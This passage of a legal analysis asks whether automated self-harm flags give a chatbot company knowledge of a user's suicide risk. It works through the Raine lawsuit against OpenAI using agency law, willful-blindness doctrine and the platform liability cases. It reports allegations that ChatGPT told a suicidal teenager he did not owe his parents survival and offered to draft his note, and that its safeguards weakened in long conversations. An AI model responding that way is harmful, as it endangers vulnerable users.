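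By the same rule, if OpenAI pays someone to read flagged conversations and that person reads one, OpenAI knows what was in it. This would usually be true of an outside contractor too. But the words "has reason to know" also cover facts that the agent should have noticed but didn't, so a plaintiff who has to prove actual knowledge must show that the agent was aware of the fact.

### Why a classifier is not an agent

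The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. A moderation classifier is not a person and cannot consent. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. The law instead treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", a phrase quoted by JOLT Digest, an online law publication at Harvard.

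The rule that software is a tool both helps and hurts a company. Because the classifier is a tool, there is no agent whose knowledge the law can impute to OpenAI. But a company is responsible for what it does with its tools, so if the classifier blocks a reply, OpenAI has blocked it. The rule is therefore much more useful for deciding who acted than for deciding who knew.

The rule may change. Powell expects autonomous AI to test it, and Desai (2026) examines calls to treat software agents like human agents in law. That debate is mostly about programs that carry out a user's instructions, such as buying something. A classifier that only returns numbers is much less like a human agent. Even if a court accepted that software could be an agent, it would still have to decide whether a classifier that scores a sentence 0.9 "knows" anything about the person who wrote it.

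### The argument that an unread flag is not knowledge

Actual knowledge is real awareness, and a company can be aware of something only through people. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) quotes a California appeal court's remark that corporations "do not have minds capable of recklessness, wickedness, or intent to injure or deceive". If nobody at OpenAI read a flag, nobody had awareness that the law could impute to the company.

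The closest test of this argument may be *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a Ninth Circuit criminal case about email. Google's software computed a hash value, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, for each uploaded file. It compared these values with those of images that Google employees had previously viewed and classified as child sexual abuse material. In June 2015, the software found that four of Luke Wilson's email attachments matched and automatically reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passed them to a police task force in San Diego. No one at Google or the center had opened the attachments. An officer then opened them without a warrant.

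American police can usually repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but they need one to go further. The court rejected the prosecutors' argument that the officer had only confirmed what Google's employees "already knew and could say". Google had kept hash values and general labels but not the original images, and the record did not identify the employee who had viewed them, so no identified employee "knew and could say" what the images showed. The officer learned much more from opening the attachments than from the labels, and the court vacated Wilson's conviction.

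This reasoning could help OpenAI. If an employee doesn't know what a file contains just because it nearly exactly matches a known image, an employee surely doesn't know what a new sentence says just because a classifier scored it. Somebody at Google had at least looked at an image and judged it illegal, while nobody at OpenAI had seen Adam Raine's messages before the classifier scored them.

But the judges in *Wilson* were deciding whether the police had invaded a man's privacy, not whether Google was liable for what was on its servers. They could find that no employee had seen the images without deciding whether Google knew enough to act on them. They even repeated a lower court's statement that Google "became aware" of the four files.

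The Fifth and Sixth Circuits allowed such searches in similar cases, and the Sixth relied on a finding that hash matching was highly reliable. The Second Circuit sided with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but added that a match might well give the police enough evidence to obtain a warrant. A match can therefore be a good reason to believe something about a file that nobody has seen.

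*Wilson* also has limited weight in the Raines' case. They are suing in California's state courts, which don't have to follow the federal court's view. The Ninth Circuit mentions in a footnote that a California appeal court had already upheld the search of the same four images.

### "Actual knowledge" in the child abuse reporting law

Google made its report under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a federal statute that uses the phrase "actual knowledge". Once an online service has actual knowledge of facts or circumstances from which a violation involving child sexual abuse material is apparent, it must report them as soon as reasonably possible. The statute does not require services to search for this material. A service that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined.

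The judges in *Wilson* described Google's automatic report as one that federal law required. If they were right, Google had actual knowledge of the relevant facts before anyone opened the attachments. This description is the best support in the case for the families suing chatbot companies, but the judges only assumed that the law required the report. Nobody disputed it, so they had no reason to consider whether software alone could trigger the duty. Google might have reported the files as a precaution.

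The statute also requires less than the words "actual knowledge" suggest, because the service needs to know only of facts that make a violation apparent. Under a similar rule for chatbots, it might be enough that OpenAI knew a user had sent messages that appeared suicidal, which is easier to prove than knowledge that the user was suicidal. But the statute doesn't cover suicide risk, so a court could use it only as a comparison.

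### The argument that a flag is knowledge

OpenAI designed its classifier to detect messages about self-harm. The system can store the result and act on it within moments, which is much of what people want from an employee who knows about a problem. It seems odd for a company to pay for this system and then say it was unaware of the messages it flagged.

Suppose a company employs 100 people to read messages for signs of suicidal intent. It knows about every case they find. The company then replaces them with a classifier that finds twice as many cases. If only people can know things, the company now knows about none of the cases. Diamantis warns elsewhere that if the law keeps equating a company's misconduct with its employees' misconduct, automation will increasingly protect companies from liability.

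This is a strong reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law already treats a flag as knowledge. To show that, the families need an existing rule under which a company can know something that no single employee knows.

### Adding up what employees know

The best-known American rule of this kind comes from the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank did not report the withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. Prosecutors charged it with willfully breaking the law.

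The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge into small pieces and should not escape liability just because no single employee has them all.

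Critics say this "collective knowledge" doctrine punishes companies for poor communication, which is closer to negligence than to knowledge. Diamantis adds a logical objection. Suppose one teller knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, a second teller at another branch knows that the same customer withdrew another $5,500, and a third employee knows the reporting rule. Adding up their knowledge gives the bank all three facts but not the conclusion that it must file a report, because nobody has put the facts together. If courts attribute every possible conclusion to a company, they treat it as though it could reason perfectly.

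By Diamantis's count, only one court has clearly endorsed the doctrine since the original case, and the Fifth Circuit rejected it in 2010. Even in the original case, the bank might have been convicted without combining what different employees knew. Diamantis writes that no employee knew both the rule and the transactions, but the First Circuit recounts testimony that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". The jury acquitted her of helping the bank break the law.

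Even at its broadest, the doctrine combines only what employees know, so a flag that nobody has read doesn't count. The doctrine would be more useful if a support worker had read a worrying email from a user and a reviewer had separately seen one of that user's messages. The Raines don't allege anything like this about Adam. They might be able to combine what different employees knew about ChatGPT in general, such as how its safeguards failed and which flags never reached a reviewer. That would help to show that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous, but not that it knew about their son.

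Another part of the trial judge's instructions may be more useful to the families. She let the jurors find that the bank had acted willfully if it showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties, and told them to consider how it had trained its employees and checked their work. A jury could ask similar questions about how OpenAI handled its flags without deciding whether the company knew about each one.

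### Diamantis's test of effort and obviousness

Diamantis proposes a compromise between requiring one employee who knows everything and attributing every possible conclusion to the company. Under his test, a company knows what its employees know at work, plus any conclusion close enough to what they know. Closeness depends on "effort" and "obviousness". Effort is what it would cost the company to build and run a system that could reach the conclusion. Obviousness is the share of similar companies that already have such a system. He wrote the test for criminal law but thinks it could work in civil cases with modest changes.

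Counting the flags on each account would have taken OpenAI little effort, because its classifier was already scoring messages. But knowing that an account has 377 flags is not the same as knowing that the user is in danger. Determining that reliably might have required people to read the conversations, and doing so for every flagged user could have taken thousands of reviewers. Reviewing only the accounts with the most flags would have taken fewer people, but it would have missed users like Alice Carrier, who allegedly mentioned suicide only about twice a month.

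Obviousness is harder for the Raines to prove. Diamantis would require a large majority of similar companies to have had a suitable system. Character.AI had an automatic pop-up by October 2024, but that doesn't show that most chatbot companies were identifying individual users at risk by April 2025. The test could become stricter for companies as more of them introduce human review. OpenAI's alerts to parents, which began five months after Adam's death, would contribute to that change.

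Diamantis's test may not cover a flag that nobody has read, because it starts from facts that employees know and asks what the company could have concluded from them. A court could extend the test to facts recorded only in a database, and his concern about automation suggests he might welcome this. But the extension would be new, and no court would be bound to adopt it.

### Looking to the programmer

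In *Quoine v. B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide what a company knew when its software had acted without anyone watching. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on a platform run by Quoine. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to sell the currency ether at about 10 bitcoin per unit if the platform had too few other orders. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems forced other customers to buy at that price, which was far above the market rate. Quoine canceled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

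Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. The two programs had made the trades automatically, so nobody at B2C2 knew about them at the time. Most of the judges therefore considered what the programmer, Boonen, had known. They asked whether he had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept its offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. They also counted anything that he or the person running the program learned before the trades. They decided that Boonen had neither actual nor constructive knowledge of the mistake.

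This approach gives the families a way to link an automated system to what a person knew. OpenAI's engineers clearly expected some users to be suicidal, and someone decided what the software would do after a flag. The Singapore judges did not require a programmer to foresee the exact details of a mistake, so a court that followed them might not require an engineer to foresee a particular user's messages.

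But the legal question in *Quoine* was whether the programmer had set out to exploit a type of mistake, and his general expectations were enough to answer it. General expectations could also support a claim that OpenAI failed to warn the public about a known danger, but not a claim that it knew Adam Raine was in crisis and ignored him.

The judges also limited their reasoning to "deterministic" programs, which do what a programmer tells them to and always give the same output for the same input. A classifier may always give the same message the same score, but no programmer wrote the rule for scoring it, because the model learned that rule from examples. Commenting on the earlier trial decision, the law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) suggested that the case might have been much harder if the computer had set the price limits itself. The judges' reasoning fits better with the ordinary code that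 acts on the score, such as "if the score is above 0.8, show a helpline". The programmer who wrote that instruction can explain why the threshold was 0.8 and why the software did nothing else.

A California court does not have to follow a Singapore decision about contracts. It might still find the approach useful, because emails and design documents could show what the engineers expected to happen to people whose messages the system flagged.

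### A score that stays in a log

The case against actual knowledge is strongest when the system stores a score in a database and nothing else happens. No employee is aware of the score, so there is no employee knowledge to impute to the company or to combine under the collective knowledge doctrine. Applying *Quoine* would show only what the engineers expected in general.

The families' best reply is that a company should not be able to use its records when they help it and disclaim them when they don't. OpenAI appears to have used such records to estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and its employees may have been able to identify those users. But being able to look something up is different from knowing it. Under current law, a stored score is probably better evidence that OpenAI should have known about a user than that it did know.

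### A score that changes what the system does

If the score instead makes a helpline appear or sends the conversation to a more careful model, the company can no longer say that the information just sat on a server. Its software treated the user as someone who might be at risk, and the law regards the software's actions as the company's own.

The reporting statute somewhat supports the view that this is knowledge, because Google's software sent a report about Wilson that the law required only if Google had actual knowledge. The programmer's state of mind also matters more here, because someone at the company decided in advance how it would treat a person who sent this kind of message, and the company then treated the user that way.

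Still, automated systems often respond to things that nobody knows about. A bank's software may block a stolen card while the customer and everyone at the bank are asleep. The bank has acted on the theft, but most people would say that it learned of the theft in the morning. A court that accepted this comparison would find that the chatbot company had responded to a risk without being aware of it. That finding seems more consistent with the existing rules, though a judge could reasonably decide that a company "knows" a fact once it has used it to decide how to treat someone.

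The company may also want credit for the response, as OpenAI does for the times ChatGPT told Adam to seek help (whether or not a flag triggered those messages). It can claim this credit without admitting that anyone knew about him, but jurors may doubt that the company was helping someone it didn't know needed help.

### A flag that an employee reads

The ordinary rule works well once a reviewer opens the conversation. Reading it is the reviewer's job, so what the reviewer learns is material to their duties and the company knows it too, whether or not the reviewer told a manager. OpenAI's alerts to parents and trusted contacts depend on this kind of review, so the company will often have actual knowledge in those cases.

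What the company knows is less clear if the employee sees only part of the record. Someone who looks at a list of accounts and scores has read only a label, much like the police officer in *Wilson* before he opened the attachments. The case of an engineer who notices a flag while repairing the database is also difficult, because the user's safety may be outside the engineer's duties.

Even staff who read the whole conversation may not know that the user is in danger. Months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's staff knew what Jesse Van Rootselaar had typed, but they did not know that she would kill anyone. Similarly, a reviewer who read a suicidal user's messages would know that the user had described a plan, but might sincerely believe that it was fiction. The company would then have actual knowledge of the messages, and the dispute would be about whether it should have recognized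 the danger.

No court appears to have decided whether an automated flag gives a chatbot company actual knowledge of a user's suicide risk. The judge in the California cases may never have to decide this, because the Raines could win on their design or negligence claims without proving that OpenAI actually knew Adam was at risk.

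## If no one read the flags, should the company have known?

A company can be negligent about a danger that nobody there noticed if reasonable care would have revealed it. The Raines may find this constructive knowledge much easier to prove than awareness, because they need to show only that a reasonable company would have had an employee reading the flags, not that anyone read them.

### What reasonable care would have uncovered

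If the amended complaint quotes Adam Raine's conversations accurately, anyone who read them in late March 2025 would have recognized the danger without help from a psychiatrist or a classifier. The Raines allege that he told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts that month, and that on March 10 it replied to one of his messages, "That sounds like active suicidal ideation."

It is harder to say whether a reasonable company would have opened the conversations. People expect a landlord to inspect the stairs, but many ChatGPT users would be upset to learn that employees routinely read their chats. However, before anyone read a conversation, OpenAI's software could have counted the flags on each account every week and sent reviewers only the accounts where the count was high and rising.

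An old shipping case suggests that a company can't always excuse itself by saying the information never reached it. In March 1928, tugboats were towing two coal barges off New Jersey when the barges sank in a gale. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but the tugs had no working radios, and most tug owners didn't supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. OpenAI may be able to show that few chatbot companies had people reviewing self-harm flags in early 2025. That would be evidence of reasonable care, but not a complete defense. If the Raines are right that OpenAI scored every message, its position is also weaker than the tug owner's in one respect, because its equipment was already working.

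Under a narrower rule in California's Civil Code, a person who actually knows of circumstances that would make a prudent person investigate has constructive notice of what the investigation would have shown. This rule fits a reviewer who saw a list of heavily flagged accounts and opened none of them. It fits an unread database less well, because OpenAI could argue that nobody knew of anything that called for investigation. The Raines would do better to rely on ordinary negligence, under which failing to look can itself be careless.

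Constructive knowledge also begins at a particular time. The two or three flags a week that the Raines allege for December might not have caught a careful company's attention, but more than 20 a week probably should have. Without the weekly counts, it is unclear how long OpenAI had to respond once it should have known.

### What a later score can prove

If an analyst calculated the scores after Adam's death, they are poor evidence that the company was warned but better evidence of what it would have found by checking. The analyst would need to have used a version of the classifier that existed in March 2025, because a company isn't careless for failing to use a tool that didn't exist yet.

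But the analyst, unlike OpenAI, knew whose account to test. A fairer test would choose a rule, such as 20 flags in a week, without looking at Adam's account, and apply it to every account active that spring. If the rule selected 2,000 accounts a week, OpenAI could have had people read them all, and they would have found his. If it selected two million, his account would have been hard to distinguish from the rest, and its high scores would prove little about what OpenAI should have known.

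Only OpenAI has the data for this test. The Raines could ask for the number of accounts without asking for anyone's messages, which would avoid most of the privacy objections to wider discovery.

### Risks that were "known or knowable"

The strict liability claim for failure to warn has its own standard, which comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician at a naval shipyard, alleged that asbestos products had damaged his lungs. The manufacturers wanted to show that even leading scientists could not have known of the danger when the products were sold. The court allowed this evidence, reasoning that nobody can warn of an unknowable risk and that liability for such risks would turn manufacturers into insurers. A plaintiff must therefore prove that the manufacturer knew of the risk or could have learned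 of it from the best "generally recognized" science of the time. The court later applied the same standard to prescription drugs in *Carlin v. Superior Court*.

Strict liability for failure to warn is harder on companies than negligence. If a manufacturer's own tests suggest that its product is safe but other scientists have found a danger, the manufacturer might reasonably decide not to print a warning. That could defeat a negligence claim, but the manufacturer would still be strictly liable. Justice Stanley Mosk, who dissented in part, doubted that the difference would matter much in practice, because both claims depend on what the manufacturer knew or should have known.

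The standard concerns the product's general danger because a warning goes to every user. Scientists could discover that asbestos causes lung disease, but the manufacturers could not have learned from any study that Carl Anderson was ill. Likewise, researchers might find that long conversations with a chatbot endanger suicidal users, but their research could not show that Adam was in danger on a particular night.

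The weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations is a better candidate for a danger OpenAI should have known about. The Raines cite a technical document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. They say it suggests that GPT-4o had a 100% success rate on self-harm instructions in OpenAI's single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The longer test doesn't seem to have required any new science, so OpenAI could presumably have run it before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024.

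OpenAI might respond that the newer test was harder in other ways, or that a result nobody had yet obtained was not part of "generally recognized" knowledge. The second argument has some force, but the California Supreme Court also described an unknowable risk as one that nobody could discover by applying the science of the time. A company that could have found the problem with an ordinary test would have trouble showing that the risk was unknowable.

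The date of distribution is also less clear for a chatbot than for a floor tile. OpenAI kept supplying GPT-4o to Adam until April 2025, and a court might count what the company could have learned by then. Later plaintiffs will have an easier time. Nolo, a publisher of legal guides, expects courts to become more skeptical of AI companies that say they weren't "on notice" of how intimately teenagers use chatbots.

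### Willful blindness

A company that deliberately avoids learning something can be treated as knowing it. The leading test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought an SEB deep fryer abroad, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to an American company. The justices found, eight to one, that there was enough evidence to treat Pentalpha as knowing it was helping others infringe a patent.

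The test requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk is recklessness, and failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed is negligence. The justices rejected a lower court's looser standard of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes the decision as the first time the Supreme Court applied willful blindness, a criminal law doctrine, to a civil patent case. The decision doesn't control a California lawsuit over a death, and the Raines don't need the doctrine to prove negligence. The doctrine would matter if some other rule required actual knowledge.

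Applying the test to a chatbot company depends on which fact the company avoided learning. For OpenAI, that fact must be that a particular user was suicidal, because it already knew that some of its users were.

A company that never builds a detector is therefore hard to call willfully blind. It has no reason to think any given user is probably suicidal, since the base rate is well under 1% and it knows nothing else about them. It also hasn't taken deliberate action to avoid finding out, unless someone canceled a planned detector for that reason. The company may still be negligent, like the owner of the tugs without radios.

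A company that builds a detector and hides its results comes much closer to willful blindness. Suppose a pilot study finds that 60% of accounts with more than 20 flags belong to people at risk, and a manager then removes the reviewers' access to the list of those accounts. The manager believes that each person on the list is probably at risk and has kept anyone from finding out who they are. This resembles Pentalpha's silence toward its lawyer. A court would still have to decide whether 60% is a "high probability", and whether a belief about everyone on a list counts as a belief about each of them. If nobody did the study or thought about the list, nobody had the necessary belief, and leaving the flags unread was at worst reckless. The Raines allege that OpenAI chose not to use its safeguards for conversations about suicide, but they don't allege that anyone hid a list.

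A very high threshold is the hardest design to judge, because every threshold misses some people in danger. A company might raise its threshold from 0.8 to 0.99 because reviewers were spending too much time on messages from novelists, and it wanted to help more people with the same staff. If it raised the threshold because a lawyer had warned that every alert would create evidence, that would look like willful blindness. The flags would be identical in both cases, so a plaintiff would need emails about the decision and the test results the company had at the time. A threshold so high that it missed even the company's own examples of suicidal messages would be hard to explain innocently.

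### General and specific knowledge in the platform cases

Courts have often had to decide whether an online platform knew enough about what its users were doing. In the Second Circuit's *Viacom Int'l, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), media companies sued over about 79,000 video clips. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a service from copyright claims over its users' uploads, but the service can lose this protection if it knows that material is infringing and doesn't promptly remove it. The court held that this knowledge must be of specific material, because a service can't remove a clip without knowing which one it is. YouTube employees' estimate that 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material was not enough by itself. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is far weaker evidence about any one user than YouTube's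 estimate was about any one clip.

The Act also removes protection from a service that is aware of facts making infringement "apparent", which lawyers call red-flag knowledge. This requires more than constructive knowledge, because someone must actually be aware of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. Under a similar rule for suicide risk, an unread flag would probably not be enough. The rule might be satisfied if a reviewer read Adam's messages and unreasonably took them for fiction, because the reviewer would have known the facts even without recognizing the risk.

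The Second Circuit sent Viacom's copyright case against YouTube back because a jury could infer from internal emails that YouTube knew about particular clips. One founder had listed well-known shows that he could still find on the site. When another wanted to reject some beer commercials, a third replied, "can we please leave these in a bit longer?" The court added that willful blindness could also establish knowledge, even though the Digital Millennium Copyright Act doesn't make services monitor their users. A similar internal email about Adam's account would help the Raines more than hundreds of automated scores.

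In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a victim of an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for aiding and abetting the attack. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, summarizes the ruling as holding that generalized knowledge of terrorists' possible use of an open service is not enough for liability.

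The justices said that someone who aids a wrong need not know all its details. They put more weight on the passivity of the companies, which had treated ISIS like any other user and at most "stood back and watched". They also noted that the law imposes no general duty to rescue, although inaction can be wrongful if a person has an independent duty to act.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a more mixed approach in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which concerned copyright claims against YouTube and a file-hosting company. An operator loses the European Union's protection for hosting services only if it knows of specific illegal acts. But it can be directly responsible for infringement if it knows or should know in general that users are sharing works illegally, and fails to adopt the technical measures that a reasonably diligent operator would use. General knowledge can therefore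 oblige a company to build a suitable system without obliging it to remove a particular file. This is close to the Raines' argument about negligence, though a European copyright ruling has no authority in California.

The European judges also said that using software to detect infringing videos does not by itself give a platform knowledge and control of their content. Brookings' *The long reach of Taamneh* raises the possibility that American plaintiffs will persuade courts that it does.

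The closest parallel to repeated flags on one account may be the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). According to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*, music companies used more than 163,000 infringement notices from a monitoring firm to argue that Cox, an internet provider, had knowingly kept repeat infringers online to preserve its subscription revenue. A jury awarded them $1 billion. The justices reversed the judgment on contributory liability, which concerns helping others infringe. As the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center summarizes the decision, a provider is liable on that basis only if it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Even knowing that particular customers were infringing would not have been enough to make Cox liable on that basis.

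### Whether repeated flags are specific enough

In *Viacom*, the Second Circuit required specific knowledge so that a service would know what to remove. 377 flags on one account serve that purpose by showing a company exactly where to look, but the rule still requires somebody to be aware of them. OpenAI could also argue that the flags showed only that the account was worth checking, not that the user was in danger, just as a copyrighted clip on YouTube might have been there with the owner's permission.

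In the platform cases, other people produced the material, such as the clips on YouTube and ISIS's propaganda on Twitter. The Raines' case differs because ChatGPT wrote its side of every conversation with Adam, and the Raines object mainly to what it wrote. It would therefore be odd to say that OpenAI merely stood by.

Copyright owners can search a public website and report infringing material. Adam allegedly told ChatGPT that no one else knew about his suicide attempts. If that was true, no outsider could have notified OpenAI, and its own systems were the only realistic source of a warning.

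The demand for specific knowledge also comes from a copyright statute and from the law on helping others do wrong. Negligence law has no general rule requiring it. A driver who speeds past a school can be negligent knowing only that children may be crossing, without knowing which child will be. The Raines can therefore use OpenAI's general knowledge to argue that it should have designed ChatGPT differently or warned its users. Specific knowledge matters more to the argument that OpenAI should have stepped in to help Adam, and even there a jury might accept that the company should have known.

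### Scale, false alarms and hindsight

OpenAI can reply that it handles far too many conversations to investigate every sign of distress. The justices in *Taamneh* were impressed by similar numbers, such as the 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute. But they also understood that the platforms transmitted most content without inspecting it. OpenAI, by contrast, allegedly scored every message. Since the software has already scored the messages, their volume is a poor reason not to sort them, even if it is a good reason not to read them all. If a rule selected 2,000 accounts a week and each took ten minutes to review, OpenAI would need about eight full-time reviewers. At two million accounts a week, it would need more than 8,000, and its defense would be much stronger.

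The argument from false alarms depends on what the Raines say OpenAI should have known. The flags alone may not have been reliable enough for a reasonable company to conclude that Adam was suicidal. They could still have given it reason to review his account, and his messages would have provided the remaining evidence. False alarms make such reviews more expensive, but they are also the reason to have a person do them.

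Hindsight is a more serious problem, because jurors will read Adam's messages knowing how he died, and a warning can seem obvious once they know which of a million users to think about. Testing the same rule on every account would correct for some of this. Hindsight is also less of a problem for the last weeks of his life, because he had allegedly reported several suicide attempts by then, and recognizing such a report doesn't require predicting anything. It is more of a problem in Kristie Carrier's lawsuit, because her daughter allegedly mentioned suicide much less often.

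## If the company knew, what would that change in court?

If the Raines discovered that an OpenAI reviewer had read about Adam's suicide attempts in his account in March 2025 and done nothing, they would have proof of actual knowledge, the hardest kind of knowledge to prove. Nothing public suggests that this happened. Even with that proof, their claim that ChatGPT was badly designed would be barely affected, and they probably still wouldn't have enough for punitive damages. OpenAI could also still argue that it had no legal duty to step in.

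### What each claim requires

The table shows what a family suing in California has to prove about knowledge or intent, and whose knowledge or intent counts.

| Claim or remedy | What the family must prove | Whose state of mind counts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | Nothing about knowledge | Nobody's |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | The risk was known or knowable | The company's, or that of scientists at the time |
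| Negligence | A reasonable company would have foreseen the harm | The company's, including what it should have known |
| Deliberately encouraging a suicide (Penal Code section 401) | Someone meant to help or encourage it | The person who gave the help or encouragement |
| Punitive damages | Conscious disregard of people's safety | An officer, director or managing agent |

The reviewer's visit would hardly matter to the design claim, which is about the product. The Raines rely on both of California's tests for a defective design, which are whether the product's risks outweigh its benefits and whether it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

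According to Daily Journal, Judge Seeborg let the federal lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide continue, reasoning that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks the defendants knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A company with thousands of flags for violence might therefore have known little about the risk of suicide. This could be a problem for Joel Gavalas, because Google's 38 "sensitive query" markers may not have concerned self-harm at all.

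Knowledge affects a negligence claim in two ways. Jurors ask whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and whether this company took enough care given what it knew or should have known. A helpline message may be a reasonable response to a user who might be writing a novel, but sending it again looks much less reasonable once a reviewer has read that the user has attempted suicide several times.

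Foreseeability also gets easier to prove with time. The Raines cite a September 2025 interview in which Sam Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He said this five months after Adam's death, so the estimate is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive. It is stronger evidence for the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforced his troubling ideas about life and death over the preceding three months.

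### Punitive damages and the managing agent

Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. California courts take conscious disregard to mean that the defendant knew the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them.

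When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or "managing agent" must have had that state of mind or approved the conduct. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine company policy. Supervising employees is not enough. The manager in *White* qualified because she ran eight stores and had real authority over how they operated.

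The invented reviewer almost certainly would not qualify. A court would impute the reviewer's knowledge to OpenAI for an ordinary negligence claim, but the Raines could not use it to punish the company unless someone much more senior was involved. They would do better to find out who decided that self-harm flags should not go to reviewers, and what that person had read about the likely results. To justify punishing the company, a monthly summary of flags in an executive's inbox could help them more than 377 entries in a database.

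The Raines already direct much of this argument at Altman, who as chief executive is an officer. They allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Even if they prove that, they must also show that he understood the probable danger to users and was not just optimistic about the product.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that an internal OpenAI safety team recommended sending Jesse Van Rootselaar's chats to the police and that the company's leaders vetoed the recommendation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They also allege that the decision was up to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. The victims' chance of punitive damages under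 California law could depend on who made the decision.

California generally doesn't allow punitive damages for wrongful death, so the Raines ask for them through the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived.

### Deliberately encouraging a suicide

Families can't prosecute OpenAI under section 401 of the Penal Code, which bans deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide, but they can cite it in civil claims. The Raines cite it in their unfair competition claim. The families in four related cases use it to argue negligence per se, a rule that presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety law. One of those families, Zane Shamblin's, also cites the manslaughter statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

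Knowing that someone is suicidal does not violate section 401. The invented reviewer did nothing, which is not encouragement. ChatGPT's alleged replies are closer to what the statute prohibits. When Adam worried about how his death would affect his parents, ChatGPT allegedly answered that he didn't owe them survival and offered to help him write them a letter. The Raines argue that any therapist, teacher or other human being would face prosecution for the same conduct.

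That may be true, but a jury would normally infer from those words that a human writer meant them. Here, a court would have to find the intention somewhere at OpenAI instead. The most likely candidate is whoever approved the rule that ChatGPT should not "change or quit the conversation", but the same document also included an instruction to offer crisis resources. It seems more plausible that this person was careless about suicidal users, or too keen to keep them talking, than that they wanted to encourage anyone to die.

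### Why knowing about a danger does not create a duty to act

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, and knowing about a danger does not usually create a duty to protect someone from it. In an example from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a widely cited summary of American law, a man sees a blind stranger about to step in front of a car. The man could stop him with a word but says nothing, and he is not liable.

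The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them when they were teenagers sued the sport's national body and the U.S. Olympic Committee. The court held that a defendant who did not create a danger has a duty to protect people from it only if there is a "special relationship" or some other recognized reason. The foreseeability of the harm can limit this duty but cannot create it. The Olympic Committee therefore owed the athletes no duty, even though they alleged it knew that abuse by coaches was a problem.

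If the Raines rely only on OpenAI's failure to intervene, they must first show a relationship that obliged it to intervene. The closest comparisons are therapists, pastors and universities.

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him, and he later killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty can therefore apply to a therapist who did not recognize the danger but should have, which the law calls constructive knowledge.

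A 1985 California statute narrowed this duty, making a psychotherapist liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to disclose threats, and four with neither.

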